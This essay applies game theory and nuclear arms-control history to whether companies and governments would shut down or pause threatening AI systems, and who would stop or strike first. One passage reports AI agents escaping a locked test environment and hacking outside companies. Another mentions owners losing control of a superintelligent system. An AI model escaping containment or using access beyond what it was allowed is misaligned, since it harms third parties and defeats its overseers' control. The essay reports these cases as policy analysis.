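# Would powerful actors shut down AI systems that threaten them, and who would move first?

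## Why an actor might shut down a threatening AI system, and why it might wait

Companies and governments that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems can shut them down, but they may not do so even if a system comes to threaten their own interests. Economists and political scientists developed most of the relevant theory during and after the Cold War to explain arms races, surprise attacks and why people leave burdensome work to others. According to that theory, an actor without competitors should stop a system once the danger outweighs the benefit. An actor with competitors may leave the same system running because it would bear the losses from a shutdown alone, while its rivals would share the added safety and take over its place in the market or the balance of power.

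By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories argued that no single company could slow down alone, given "intense competitive pressure".

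### Who can shut down what

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, have the most direct control over them. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, can order a company to stop, ban a system from their own offices, or use force against a foreign one. Data centre owners and chipmakers can withhold hardware. Large customers such as banks and armed forces can only stop using a system, though losing a big enough customer is serious for the system's maker.

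An actor's own AI system may threaten it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training. A rival's system can threaten an actor by taking away its customers or, between states, its military standing. A supplier's model can also become a threat without malfunctioning, because a ministry that runs its daily work on the model depends on the supplier's security and goodwill.

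Shutdown means disabling an AI system. An operator can end the system's runs, the computing jobs in which it trains or works. It can also lock the weights, the learned numbers that anyone with suitable computers could use to start a new copy. A cloud company can cut the system off from its computers, and a government can cut it off from its users. Some of these measures are much easier to reverse than others. For example, a run can restart within hours if somebody still has the weights. A pause is milder than a shutdown. It temporarily halts the training or release of new models, while existing ones usually keep running. Pacing is milder still, since it slows improvement without halting it.

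"Moving first" can mean stopping first, which is shutting down or pausing one's own system before rivals do the same, or striking first, which is disabling a rival's system or programme before the rival can use it. Everyone is tempted to put off stopping, since whoever stops early bears the losses alone, but an attack may come too late if the rival has already finished its system, so actors considering one are tempted to hurry.

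### The decision alone and with a rival

For a lone actor, the rule is to shut down a system if the expected harm to the actor itself exceeds the benefit it would lose. Suppose a company's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that would do the company 500 units of harm. The expected harm is 25 units, so if switching the system off would lose the company 10 units of benefit, it should switch it off and would come out 15 units ahead. If the company expected to bear only a fifth of the damage, with strangers bearing the rest, it would count only 5 units of expected harm and keep the system running.

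If a rival runs an identical system, the two systems together create a 10% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 500, and each system causes half of that risk. Stopping still means giving up 10. A side that stops alone loses a further 30 in position, as customers, staff or military advantage pass to the other. Gains and losses here are measured against the situation in which both keep running. If both stop, each avoids an expected loss of 50 and gives up 10, for a net gain of 40. A side that stops alone removes only its own half of the risk, worth 25, and loses 40, for a net loss of 15. A side that keeps running while its rival stops gives up nothing, gains 25 from the lower risk, and also gains an advantage over the rival, *g*.

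| Payoff to one side | Rival stops | Rival keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | +40 | −15 |
| Keep running | 25 + *g* | 0 |

If *g* is 30, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Running yields 55 rather than 40 if the rival stops, and 0 rather than −15 if the rival runs. Each side therefore does better by running whatever the other does, so both run and get 0, when each could have had 40 if both had stopped.

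If *g* is only 5, running alone yields 30, and a side that knows its rival will stop prefers to stop as well. The game is then a stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied to disarmament. If all the hunters keep their posts, they trap a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others will still chase the rabbit.

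The payoffs in the table determine how confident a side must be that the other will stop before it stops too. Let *p* be that confidence. Stopping is then worth 40*p* − 15(1 − *p*) on average, and running is worth 30*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.6, so a side stops only if it is more than 60% confident that the other will. For other values of *g*, the threshold is 15/(30 − *g*). It is 50% when running alone brings no advantage, 75% when *g* is 10, and 100% when *g* is 15, where the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

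When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. This was in effect an answer about *p*. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats the reply as a case of the "assurance dilemma", the difficulty of knowing that an adversary will keep its word. The 30 in lost position is also debatable. The essay *America First* points out that the need for global coordination rests on the premise that China might otherwise overtake the United States, and anyone who doubts this will think the United States would lose much less by stopping alone.

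Axios called the companies' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, maintain that states instead face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Advocates of a race believe that artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman start from this premise and reason that rivals would then have grounds to attack the project before it was finished. They add that a system able to overpower a superpower's armies would also endanger its owner if the owner lost control of it, and that whoever did control it would hold more power at home than a democracy could check. These risks would make winning worth far less than it appears, so *g* in the example would be small. The argument depends on the premise of a decisive military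 advantage. For a government that expects AI to bring only an ordinary industrial lead, the prisoner's dilemma may still be the better description.

The kind of game also depends on the chance of disaster. With *g* held at 5, the two sides gain nothing by stopping together if that chance is below 2%. Between 2% and 6% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and between 6% and 16% they are in a stag hunt. Above 16%, each side does best to stop even if the other does not.

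Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, found a similar sequence in a fuller model. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers. They varied the harm from losing control, the winner's advantage, the capability gap between the states and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. When the states judge the harm from a catastrophe to be low enough, the only stable outcome is a race. As that harm rises, a mutual pause becomes stable if each trusts the other, and eventually both pause out of self-interest. With a smaller winner's advantage, pausing becomes rational at a lower level of harm, and moderate uncertainty about the technology widens the range in which pausing is rational.

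Their model also has an outcome that the symmetrical example cannot produce. When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, since it is likely to win anyway and fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The leader is therefore more likely to stop first, but it also has a reason to hesitate, because the laggard could overtake it during a pause. The model cannot be used to determine which of these situations the United States and China are in. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly perceive a high cost of lost control, but their evidence consists largely of opinion polls and open letters, which record the views of researchers and the public, and governments may weigh the matter differently.

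Jervis listed what makes cooperation likelier in games of this kind: larger gains from mutual restraint, smaller gains from cheating, greater losses if both sides cheat, smaller losses for a side that restrains itself while the other cheats, and a stronger expectation that the other will cooperate. He thought the fear of being exploited did most to keep states from cooperating. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before it decides. In the example, with *g* at 5, reducing the loss of position from 30 to 10 would change the value of stopping alone from −15 to +5, so neither side would need to trust the other.

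### When one actor can protect all

If the chance of disaster rises to 18% and *g* to 40, the order of the payoffs changes again. Each side now gets 80 if both stop and still gets 0 if both run. If only one stops, it gets 5 and the other gets 85. Each side would prefer that the other stop, but would stop itself if it were sure the other would not. Game theorists call this Chicken. Jervis explains that a player's best tactic is then to convince the other that it will stand firm whatever happens. Two companies in that position might spend months trying to convince each other that they will keep running, even if both agree that at least one of them has to stop.

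When more than two actors face a danger that any one of them could remove for everybody, they have the problem that Diekmann (1985) analysed in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. One example might be a dangerous system that has copied itself onto the machines of several cloud companies, if any one of them could disable it everywhere but would lose some business by doing so. Each actor gains *U* if at least one of them acts, and nothing if nobody does. Any actor that acts also loses *K*, which is smaller than *U*. An actor does best to act if none of the others will, and otherwise to hold back, so neither choice is always best.

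If the actors are alike and cannot agree on who acts, then in equilibrium each waits with a probability *q* that makes acting and waiting equally good. Acting always yields *U* − *K*, the benefit of a shutdown minus the loss from carrying it out. Waiting yields *U* if someone else acts and nothing if all the other *N* − 1 actors wait too, which happens with probability *q*^(*N* − 1). Setting the two expected payoffs equal gives *q* = (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*N* − 1)), and the chance that nobody acts is *q*^*N*. If *K* is a quarter of *U*, two actors each wait 25% of the time, and the chance that both wait is about 6%. Five actors each wait about 71% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is about 18%. That chance approaches 25% as the group grows.

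In laboratory experiments, people volunteer more often than the theory predicts. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) tested 328 students at the University of Mannheim, playing for small sums of money. When acting cost half of the benefit, 39% of players in pairs waited, against a predicted 50%, and 72% did in groups of five, against a predicted 84%. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) confirmed that individuals volunteer less often in larger groups. It also found that outcomes with no volunteer became rarer as groups grew, the opposite of what the theory predicts, and could account for this by adding some random noise to the players' choices. The rise from 6% to 18% therefore applies to perfectly calculating players and is a poor forecast of what people do.

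Diekmann's students also played versions in which one player could act at a lower cost than the others. Oddly, the equilibrium formula predicts that this player should be less willing to act. In pairs, the students did the reverse. Players with a cost of 10, facing a partner whose cost was 50, waited only 5% of the time, while players in the partner's position waited 81% of the time. Apparently both could see which of them was expected to act. In groups of five, where one player had a cost of 40 and the others 50, 70% of the players with the lower cost waited, compared with 44% of those with the higher cost. An AI company or government that can plainly end a danger with far less loss than its one rival can therefore expect the rival to leave it to act. In a larger group with small differences in cost, the experiment gives no reason to count on the best-placed actor.

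### Why a deal that suits everyone can still fail

A payoff table leaves out talking, bargaining and signing agreements, which are most of what governments do. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 political science article, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict for a related reason. It called for better models of how parties enforce agreements without an authority above them. Three older ideas explain much of why such agreements are difficult.

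*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes how a commitment problem can lead rational states to fight. Because war is costly, there should always be some settlement that both states prefer to fighting, but they may fail to reach it if one would later have reason to break the terms and cannot bind itself in advance. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. The prospect of future dealings does not help, as it might between traders, because whoever is betrayed may not survive to deal with the other again. Between states, the problem is worst when attacking first greatly improves the odds of winning. If the improvement is large enough compared with the two sides' combined costs of fighting, no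 peaceful bargain can hold without an enforcer. The same problem can lead to preventive action, in which a state attacks a rival to stop it from becoming stronger, since the rival cannot bind itself not to use its future strength.

Jervis described the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but Germans knew that the same navy could raid their trade and seize their colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, the British thought it could only be meant for attack. Neither government had to want a war for this to happen. AI is easy to misread in the same way, because a model that can find hidden flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair can also find them in a rival's.

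The idea of a reciprocal fear of surprise attack comes from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and so on without end, and either may fire first as a result. A small initial fear seems bound to grow with each step of this reasoning until somebody shoots.

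Schelling tried to show mathematically that fear of attack builds on itself even between two calm players who know all the facts, and found that it does not. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. He then supposed that each side might attack anyway, through error or madness, with a probability known to both. If that probability is 20% for each, neither has reason to attack, and because both know this, neither needs to worry that the other will attack out of fear. Once the probability for even one side passes 50%, both choose to attack, with no gradual build-up in between. Fear does build on itself when people act from nerves, and Schelling thought something similar could happen in a government that decides by vote, where each rise in the apparent danger persuades a few more members to support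 an attack.

Katzke and Futerman describe how fear of a rival's AI project could lead a state to strike first. A state that believed the project would soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent might judge a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, by hacking or with conventional weapons, less dangerous than letting the project finish. They argue that a state can race without a significant risk of such a conflict only if its adversaries do not understand the stakes, if it can keep its project secret, or if its adversaries think they can win the race themselves. They call the attack preemptive, but by Fearon's distinctions it would be closer to preventive, because the attacker fears the rival's later strength rather than an imminent attack.

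Fearon also gave a reason not to put too much weight on the stag hunt. If two states both want restraint and lack only confidence in each other, they can talk, and he found it farfetched that just two states would fail to settle on the outcome both prefer. For AI, this suggests that if Washington and Beijing were in a stag hunt and both knew it, diplomacy should be enough. But neither can see the other's payoffs. A government with a large *g*, which intends to keep running its systems after its rival stops, has every reason to say that its *g* is small.

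### Checking equipment and checking intentions

The usual answer is verification, which means checking another party's promises by inspection, monitoring or technical means. It is a fairly good answer for equipment, because outsiders can visit data centres and see the hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work on site beside AI companies' staff, examine the machines by hand and question employees about their work, much as inspectors do at nuclear power plants and banks. Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from civilian uses of AI and from the wider economy, and they note that verification has worked best under such conditions. That expectation may hold for a secret state programme, but it is less convincing where the leading developers are commercial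 companies that use the same kinds of chips to train their most advanced models and to serve ordinary customers.

A government can state its intentions, but others cannot inspect them, and a government that planned to cheat would make the same statement. Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 shows how hard it can be to offer better evidence. Russian leaders underrated Japan's army, and the Japanese, who were willing to compromise, might have won better terms by correcting them. Simply announcing their strength would not have persuaded the Russians, and convincing them would have required explaining how Japan planned to win, which would have made winning less likely. An AI company that wanted to prove it had given up a line of research would face a similar dilemma, since the proof might require opening its laboratories to the competitors it was worried about.

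Intentions also change. Jervis observed that leaders who sincerely favour the status quo cannot bind their successors or their own later selves, and that even a perfect inspection system could not guarantee that the other side would never turn aggressive. This matters especially for AI because a shutdown is so easy to undo. A missile cut up in front of inspectors is gone, but an owner can restart an idle data centre or unlock a locked model. An inspector can confirm that a rival's system is off today but can say very little about what the rival will do next spring.

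Jervis still thought inspection was worth having because it calms immediate fears and warns of later trouble. He also saw merit in splitting one large exchange into many small ones, so that each side can check what the other has done before risking more. In the earlier example, two sides that stopped a tenth of their work at a time would each risk 1.5 per step instead of 15, provided that the loss from being cheated shrank in the same proportion. That loss might not shrink in proportion with superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman reason that superintelligence could give its first owner a decisive advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in capability, and a rival that made such a leap between two inspections would no longer need the agreement.

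## The Baruch Plan and later arms control: who gives up what first

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed to rid the world of atomic bombs, but each wanted the other to take the first serious risk. The United States, the only country with such bombs, offered to give them up once an international body controlled the world's atomic industry. The Soviet Union wanted every country to ban and destroy the bombs first and work out the controls afterwards. Neither plan was adopted, and an arms race followed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the episode for lessons that might apply to AI.

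### The American and Soviet plans

The United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons. The American position grew out of a report by a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a board of technical consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes their disagreement about timing. The consultants wanted no timetable, because they thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other nations into the plan. Acheson's committee insisted on one. Vannevar Bush, a member, pointed out that the US Army was shrinking fast while the Soviet Union kept its large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the stages to show "where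 the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

The report therefore proposed a transition by stages. The new international authority would first survey and take control of the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would hand over its plants and know-how later, on dates set by negotiators, and the report left open when it would stop making bombs. The report reassured American readers that if the scheme collapsed partway, all the working plants would still be in the United States.

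Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a stricter version to the commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, license the rest and send inspectors wherever it needed to. Once this system was working and the treaty had fixed punishments for violators, countries would stop making bombs and dispose of those they had. Baruch also said that no country should be able to escape punishment by using the veto that each of the five great powers held in the UN Security Council. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

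Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on 19 June with a draft convention. According to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, the signatories would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators. Each state would police its own citizens while a committee studied how to check that countries complied. The three-month deadline would have bound only the United States, since no other country had any stocks.

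Soviet delegates defended this order by arguing that nobody could negotiate fairly while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports that Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, replied by listing earlier weapons bans that had failed, and noted that 30 countries had signed a protocol against gas and bacteria in 1925 but all the major states kept researching both.

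The American stages resembled the small exchanges that Jervis recommended, but the two sides' risks in each stage were unequal. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists and inspectors near the start, and it could not have taken back what they learned. The United States would have kept its bombs until near the end. When Soviet delegates asked for a date, the American side answered that it would give up its weapons once the safeguards gave security to all, and it never made this more precise.

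The Soviet proposal, which abolished the bombs first and left control to a second agreement, had the opposite fault. The Soviet government conceded that nothing could guarantee the second agreement, so the United States would have given up its weapon in return for further talks. President Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it.

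On 30 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American principles, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Gromyko said that day that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto over punishment. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the plan went no further. The talks continued until November 1949, and by then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

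Baruch probably sacrificed too much for the veto clause. The Acheson and Lilienthal groups had unanimously opposed writing punishments into the plan. They saw it as a way to give other countries about a year's notice before a violator had enough bombs to be a serious threat. If the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, the other powers would have had to decide whether to go to war with it, whatever the Security Council's voting rules were. Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official, who thought Gromyko's concession on majority voting was worth exploring because it could have moved the argument from the veto to the inspectors' powers, a less sensitive subject. But Baruch insisted on his original proposal.

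### Why the talks failed

Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. On 25 December 1946, five days before the vote, Soviet physicists started their first nuclear reactor in Moscow. The United States continued making bombs, though it had only about nine in mid-1946, a number it kept secret. It was also backing out of a secret wartime agreement to share atomic know-how with Britain, its closest ally, and would not tell the British how to build a production plant. It was therefore unlikely to share that information quickly with an international authority that had Soviet members.

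A commitment problem explains the failure only if both sides preferred a deal they could trust to an arms race, and the Soviet archives give some reason to doubt that Stalin did. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway follows the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 a Soviet physicist warned Molotov that their delegation appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov suggested adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin agreed two days later. Holloway thinks that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, so it made sense to criticise Baruch while offering a coherent alternative. The cables do not show that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

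Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and added that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up his. If Stalin refused to stop partly because he expected Truman to keep his bombs, a commitment problem was at work after all, but a recollection from so long afterwards cannot show how much it mattered. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, had similarly warned that the Soviet Union would begin a secret and "rather desperate" arms race unless the United States offered it full partnership, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's history of the period. The Soviet programme was already under way when he told Truman this in September 1945.

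Historians also disagree about Truman. An article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the first bombs were built, argues that he was never willing to give up the stockpile and chose Baruch to defend American interests. The Department of Energy's account puts more weight on the Soviet troops in Europe, which American officials believed only the bomb could deter. These views are compatible, since a president who believed that would have had good reason to keep the stockpile. Wu spreads the blame more widely. She finds that American planners worked hard on making control technically effective but gave little thought to what the Soviet Union could accept, and she concludes that the concessions an agreement required of both sides were beyond the scope of ordinary diplomacy.

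American diplomats at the time mostly blamed the Soviet attitude to inspection. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called inspection the basic issue and Gromyko's proposal a disingenuous way of obscuring it. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko replied in August that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which he said could never guarantee peace. His government later offered periodic visits to declared plants but said almost nothing about finding hidden ones, so the visits would have been a poor safeguard against a state that intended to cheat.

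Of these explanations, the best supported is that the Soviet government did not really want a deal, and it is at least plausible that the American government did not either. The two governments did disagree about who should give up what first, but the disagreement also suited them both. Each could ask for terms that the other was bound to refuse, and neither had to find out what it would do if the other accepted. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but Truman never adopted the idea.

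### How inspection can help an attacker

Political scientists have since asked why arms control is uncommon even when it would save both states money. The usual answer is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete. A state can let inspectors go anywhere at any time to prove it is not arming, and because arming is expensive, it should be glad to do so if that would secure a deal. Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse because inspectors see too much.

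They set this out in a model with two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. The two bargain over disputed issues in repeated rounds. In each round, the watcher either makes an offer or takes hostile action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors, accept the offer and try to build a new weapon in secret. A deal spares both states the losses and expense of arming and fighting. The watcher can use part of that gain to reward the other state for holding back, and it withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating.

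A state must therefore expect to lose at least as much from cheating, on average, as it gains. Suppose the reward is worth 10 units. The state spends 1 unit on one attempt to build the weapon, which has a 5% chance of success, and success would leave it 100 units better off than under punishment. Ignoring the lower value of future gains, the attempt is worth 4 units on average (5 minus 1). Deterring it requires at least a 40% chance that the state will lose its reward. The state loses the reward if the weapon appears, which happens 5% of the time, or if the attempt fails and the watcher notices it. The watcher must therefore notice about 37% of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 10%, the attempt is worth 9 units, and the watcher must notice about 89%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is highest for weapons that a state could build quickly and that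 would make a great difference.

Spies and satellites can sometimes detect enough cheating to meet the requirement. If they can't, the state has to admit inspectors, who may also learn where its bases are, how well they are defended and which of its forces are weak. The more the inspectors see, the more the watcher could gain by attacking. Past a certain point, the watcher would do better to attack than to keep the deal, so the other state will not open up that far. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement. If the watcher needs to detect 37% of attempts to cheat and inspection becomes dangerous only at 50%, the two states can agree on any level in between. If inspection becomes dangerous at 30%, they cannot make a deal.

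In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned nothing except whether a state was arming, no matter how tempting the weapon. With perfect inspection, the other state would know of any cheating immediately and could respond as fast as it could have without a treaty. Signing would therefore leave it no weaker, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. Fear of cheating prevents a deal in the model only when the inspection needed to detect cheating is itself too dangerous.

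Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships, which took years to build in shipyards where spies could count them. They did not limit their armies and air forces. Checking those would have required inspectors, and the British feared that inspectors would discover how low their stocks of war material had fallen. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also guarded his life, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging his opponents to overthrow him. Saddam obstructed the visits, and American officials took this as evidence of weapons he no longer had.

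The Soviet attitude in 1946 fits this account fairly well. Inspectors with free access to Soviet territory would have found the uranium mines and the sites of new plants, and American bombers could have targeted both. The model is less helpful on the other half of the dispute, which was about when the United States should give up the weapon it already had, because it describes a state that might build a new one.

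Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said about it. But a leader who has already decided to make a deal is likely to find the risks of inspection tolerable, and one who does not want a deal can always cite them. This makes it hard to tell whether the trade-off determined the outcome or was only used to justify it.

### A treaty with inspectors and a treaty without them

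The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, abolished their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not verify compliance, because many of the missiles were on launchers that could move at night. In a first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that held secrets about radar and stealth aircraft.

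The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a narrower arrangement in which inspectors would visit listed missile sites and permanently watch the gate of one factory in each country. The Soviet factory was hard to monitor because it made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed but whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. American engineers designed a scanner that could measure the second stage through the closed canister and tell the two missiles apart without showing inspectors how the SS-25 worked.

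Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement to such methods, which eased the trade-off, but Soviet politics had also changed. Mikhail Gorbachev and his colleagues decided that the generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and overruled them. The previous leadership might have rejected the same scanner. The case is good evidence that a well-designed inspection can remove an obstacle to a deal, but weaker evidence that it can make governments want one.

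The treaty also avoided the question of who would disarm first. The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles and launchers, inspectors checked the lists, and both began destroying missiles in the same period. After 29 months, each side's deployed longer-range missiles could carry no more than 180 warheads in total, and after three years neither side could have any of these missiles. Inspectors watched the missiles being cut up, burned or blown apart. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. If one side had stalled, the other would have seen it within weeks and could have stopped too, keeping most of the missiles it still had.

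The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, is much closer to Gromyko's 1946 draft than to the Baruch Plan. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. They had nine months to destroy any they possessed, and each enforces the ban on its own territory. The treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action against itself.

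The United States gave up biological weapons first. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, before there was a treaty, and the country destroyed its military stocks over the next few years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them working on weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

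The convention doesn't fit easily with Coe and Vaynman's theory, which predicts a deal without inspectors only when a state can detect cheating well enough by its own means. In 1972 nobody could reliably detect a biological weapons laboratory from a satellite. American officials may have accepted the deal because they thought biological weapons had little military value and saw no great temptation to cheat. If so, they misjudged the Soviet Union. The theory's trade-off does help explain why the convention still has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added them, saying it would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

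The Soviet programme also supports part of an argument from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation. The institute doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and complains that the United States tends to keep to agreements long after opponents have broken them. The United States did stay in the Biological Weapons Convention after Sverdlovsk. The INF Treaty fits this argument less well, because the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and the United States eventually left over a violation.

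| Agreement | Who gives up what, and when | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All countries accept control of their atomic industry; the US gives up its bombs later | Inspectors with free access; no veto over punishment | No agreement |
| Soviet draft, 1946 | The US destroys its bombs within three months; controls to follow | To be worked out later | No agreement |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All members destroy their stocks within nine months | None beyond complaints to the Security Council | Large secret Soviet programme |
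| INF Treaty, 1987 | Both sides destroy missiles over the same three years | Inspectors at listed sites and factory gates until 2001 | 2,692 missiles destroyed; US withdrawal in 2019 |

The INF Treaty made it fairly safe to begin disarming because both sides had missiles to destroy and could destroy them in small, visible batches. Both also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a side that discovered cheating would have lost some money and pride but could still have deterred an attack. This removed much of the fear of being exploited, which Jervis thought was the main obstacle to cooperation. Similarly, Nixon could end the US biological weapons program unilaterally in 1969 because the United States relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. The Soviet Union's later violation of the Biological Weapons Convention was large, but it did not overturn the balance of power.

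In 1946 the two sides could not schedule matching cuts, because only the United States had bombs. The nearest substitute was a proposal to spread the international authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil. The plants might eventually have given each side something to fall back on if the agreement failed, but the authority would have had to build most of them first. Until then, the only working plants under the plan would have been American.

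## Attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes

A state that cannot get its rival to stop by agreement may try to destroy the rival's weapon before it is finished. Governments have often considered attacking nuclear programmes but have seldom done so. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state targeted nuclear sites in a country without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's atomic research, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, finds arguably only three attacks that singled out a nuclear programme: those in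 Norway, an Israeli raid on Iraq in 1981 and another on Syria in 2007.

### The arithmetic of preventive war

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains when a state would rather attack a rising rival than bargain with it. Suppose two states are dividing a prize, such as disputed territory, worth 1 in each of four periods. The first state is stronger for now, with a 70% chance of winning a war. The winner would keep the whole prize from then on. Each side would lose 0.1 a period by fighting. (Powell assumes that fighting destroys a share of the prize, but a fixed loss makes the sums easier.) Attacking now is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a period to the first state, or 2.4 in all.

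If the first state waits, the rival will finish its weapon after one period, and the rival's chance of winning will rise from 30% to 70%. From then on the rival could get 0.6 a period by fighting, so it will not settle for less, and the first state can keep at most 0.4. Even if the rival gives up the entire prize in the current period to avoid an attack, waiting is worth at most 1 now and 0.4 in each of three later periods, or 2.2 in total, so the first state attacks.

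Both sides would gain from a deal. War leaves the rival with only 0.2 a period, or 0.8 in all, and wastes another 0.8. If the two instead split the prize 70 to 30 throughout, the first state would get 2.8 and the rival 1.2. But the deal would give the rival only 0.9 over the last three periods, and it could get 1.8 by fighting at that point. The rival would then have good reason to demand new terms, and it cannot commit in advance not to do so. Better intelligence would not help, because both sides in the example already know everything. Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting.

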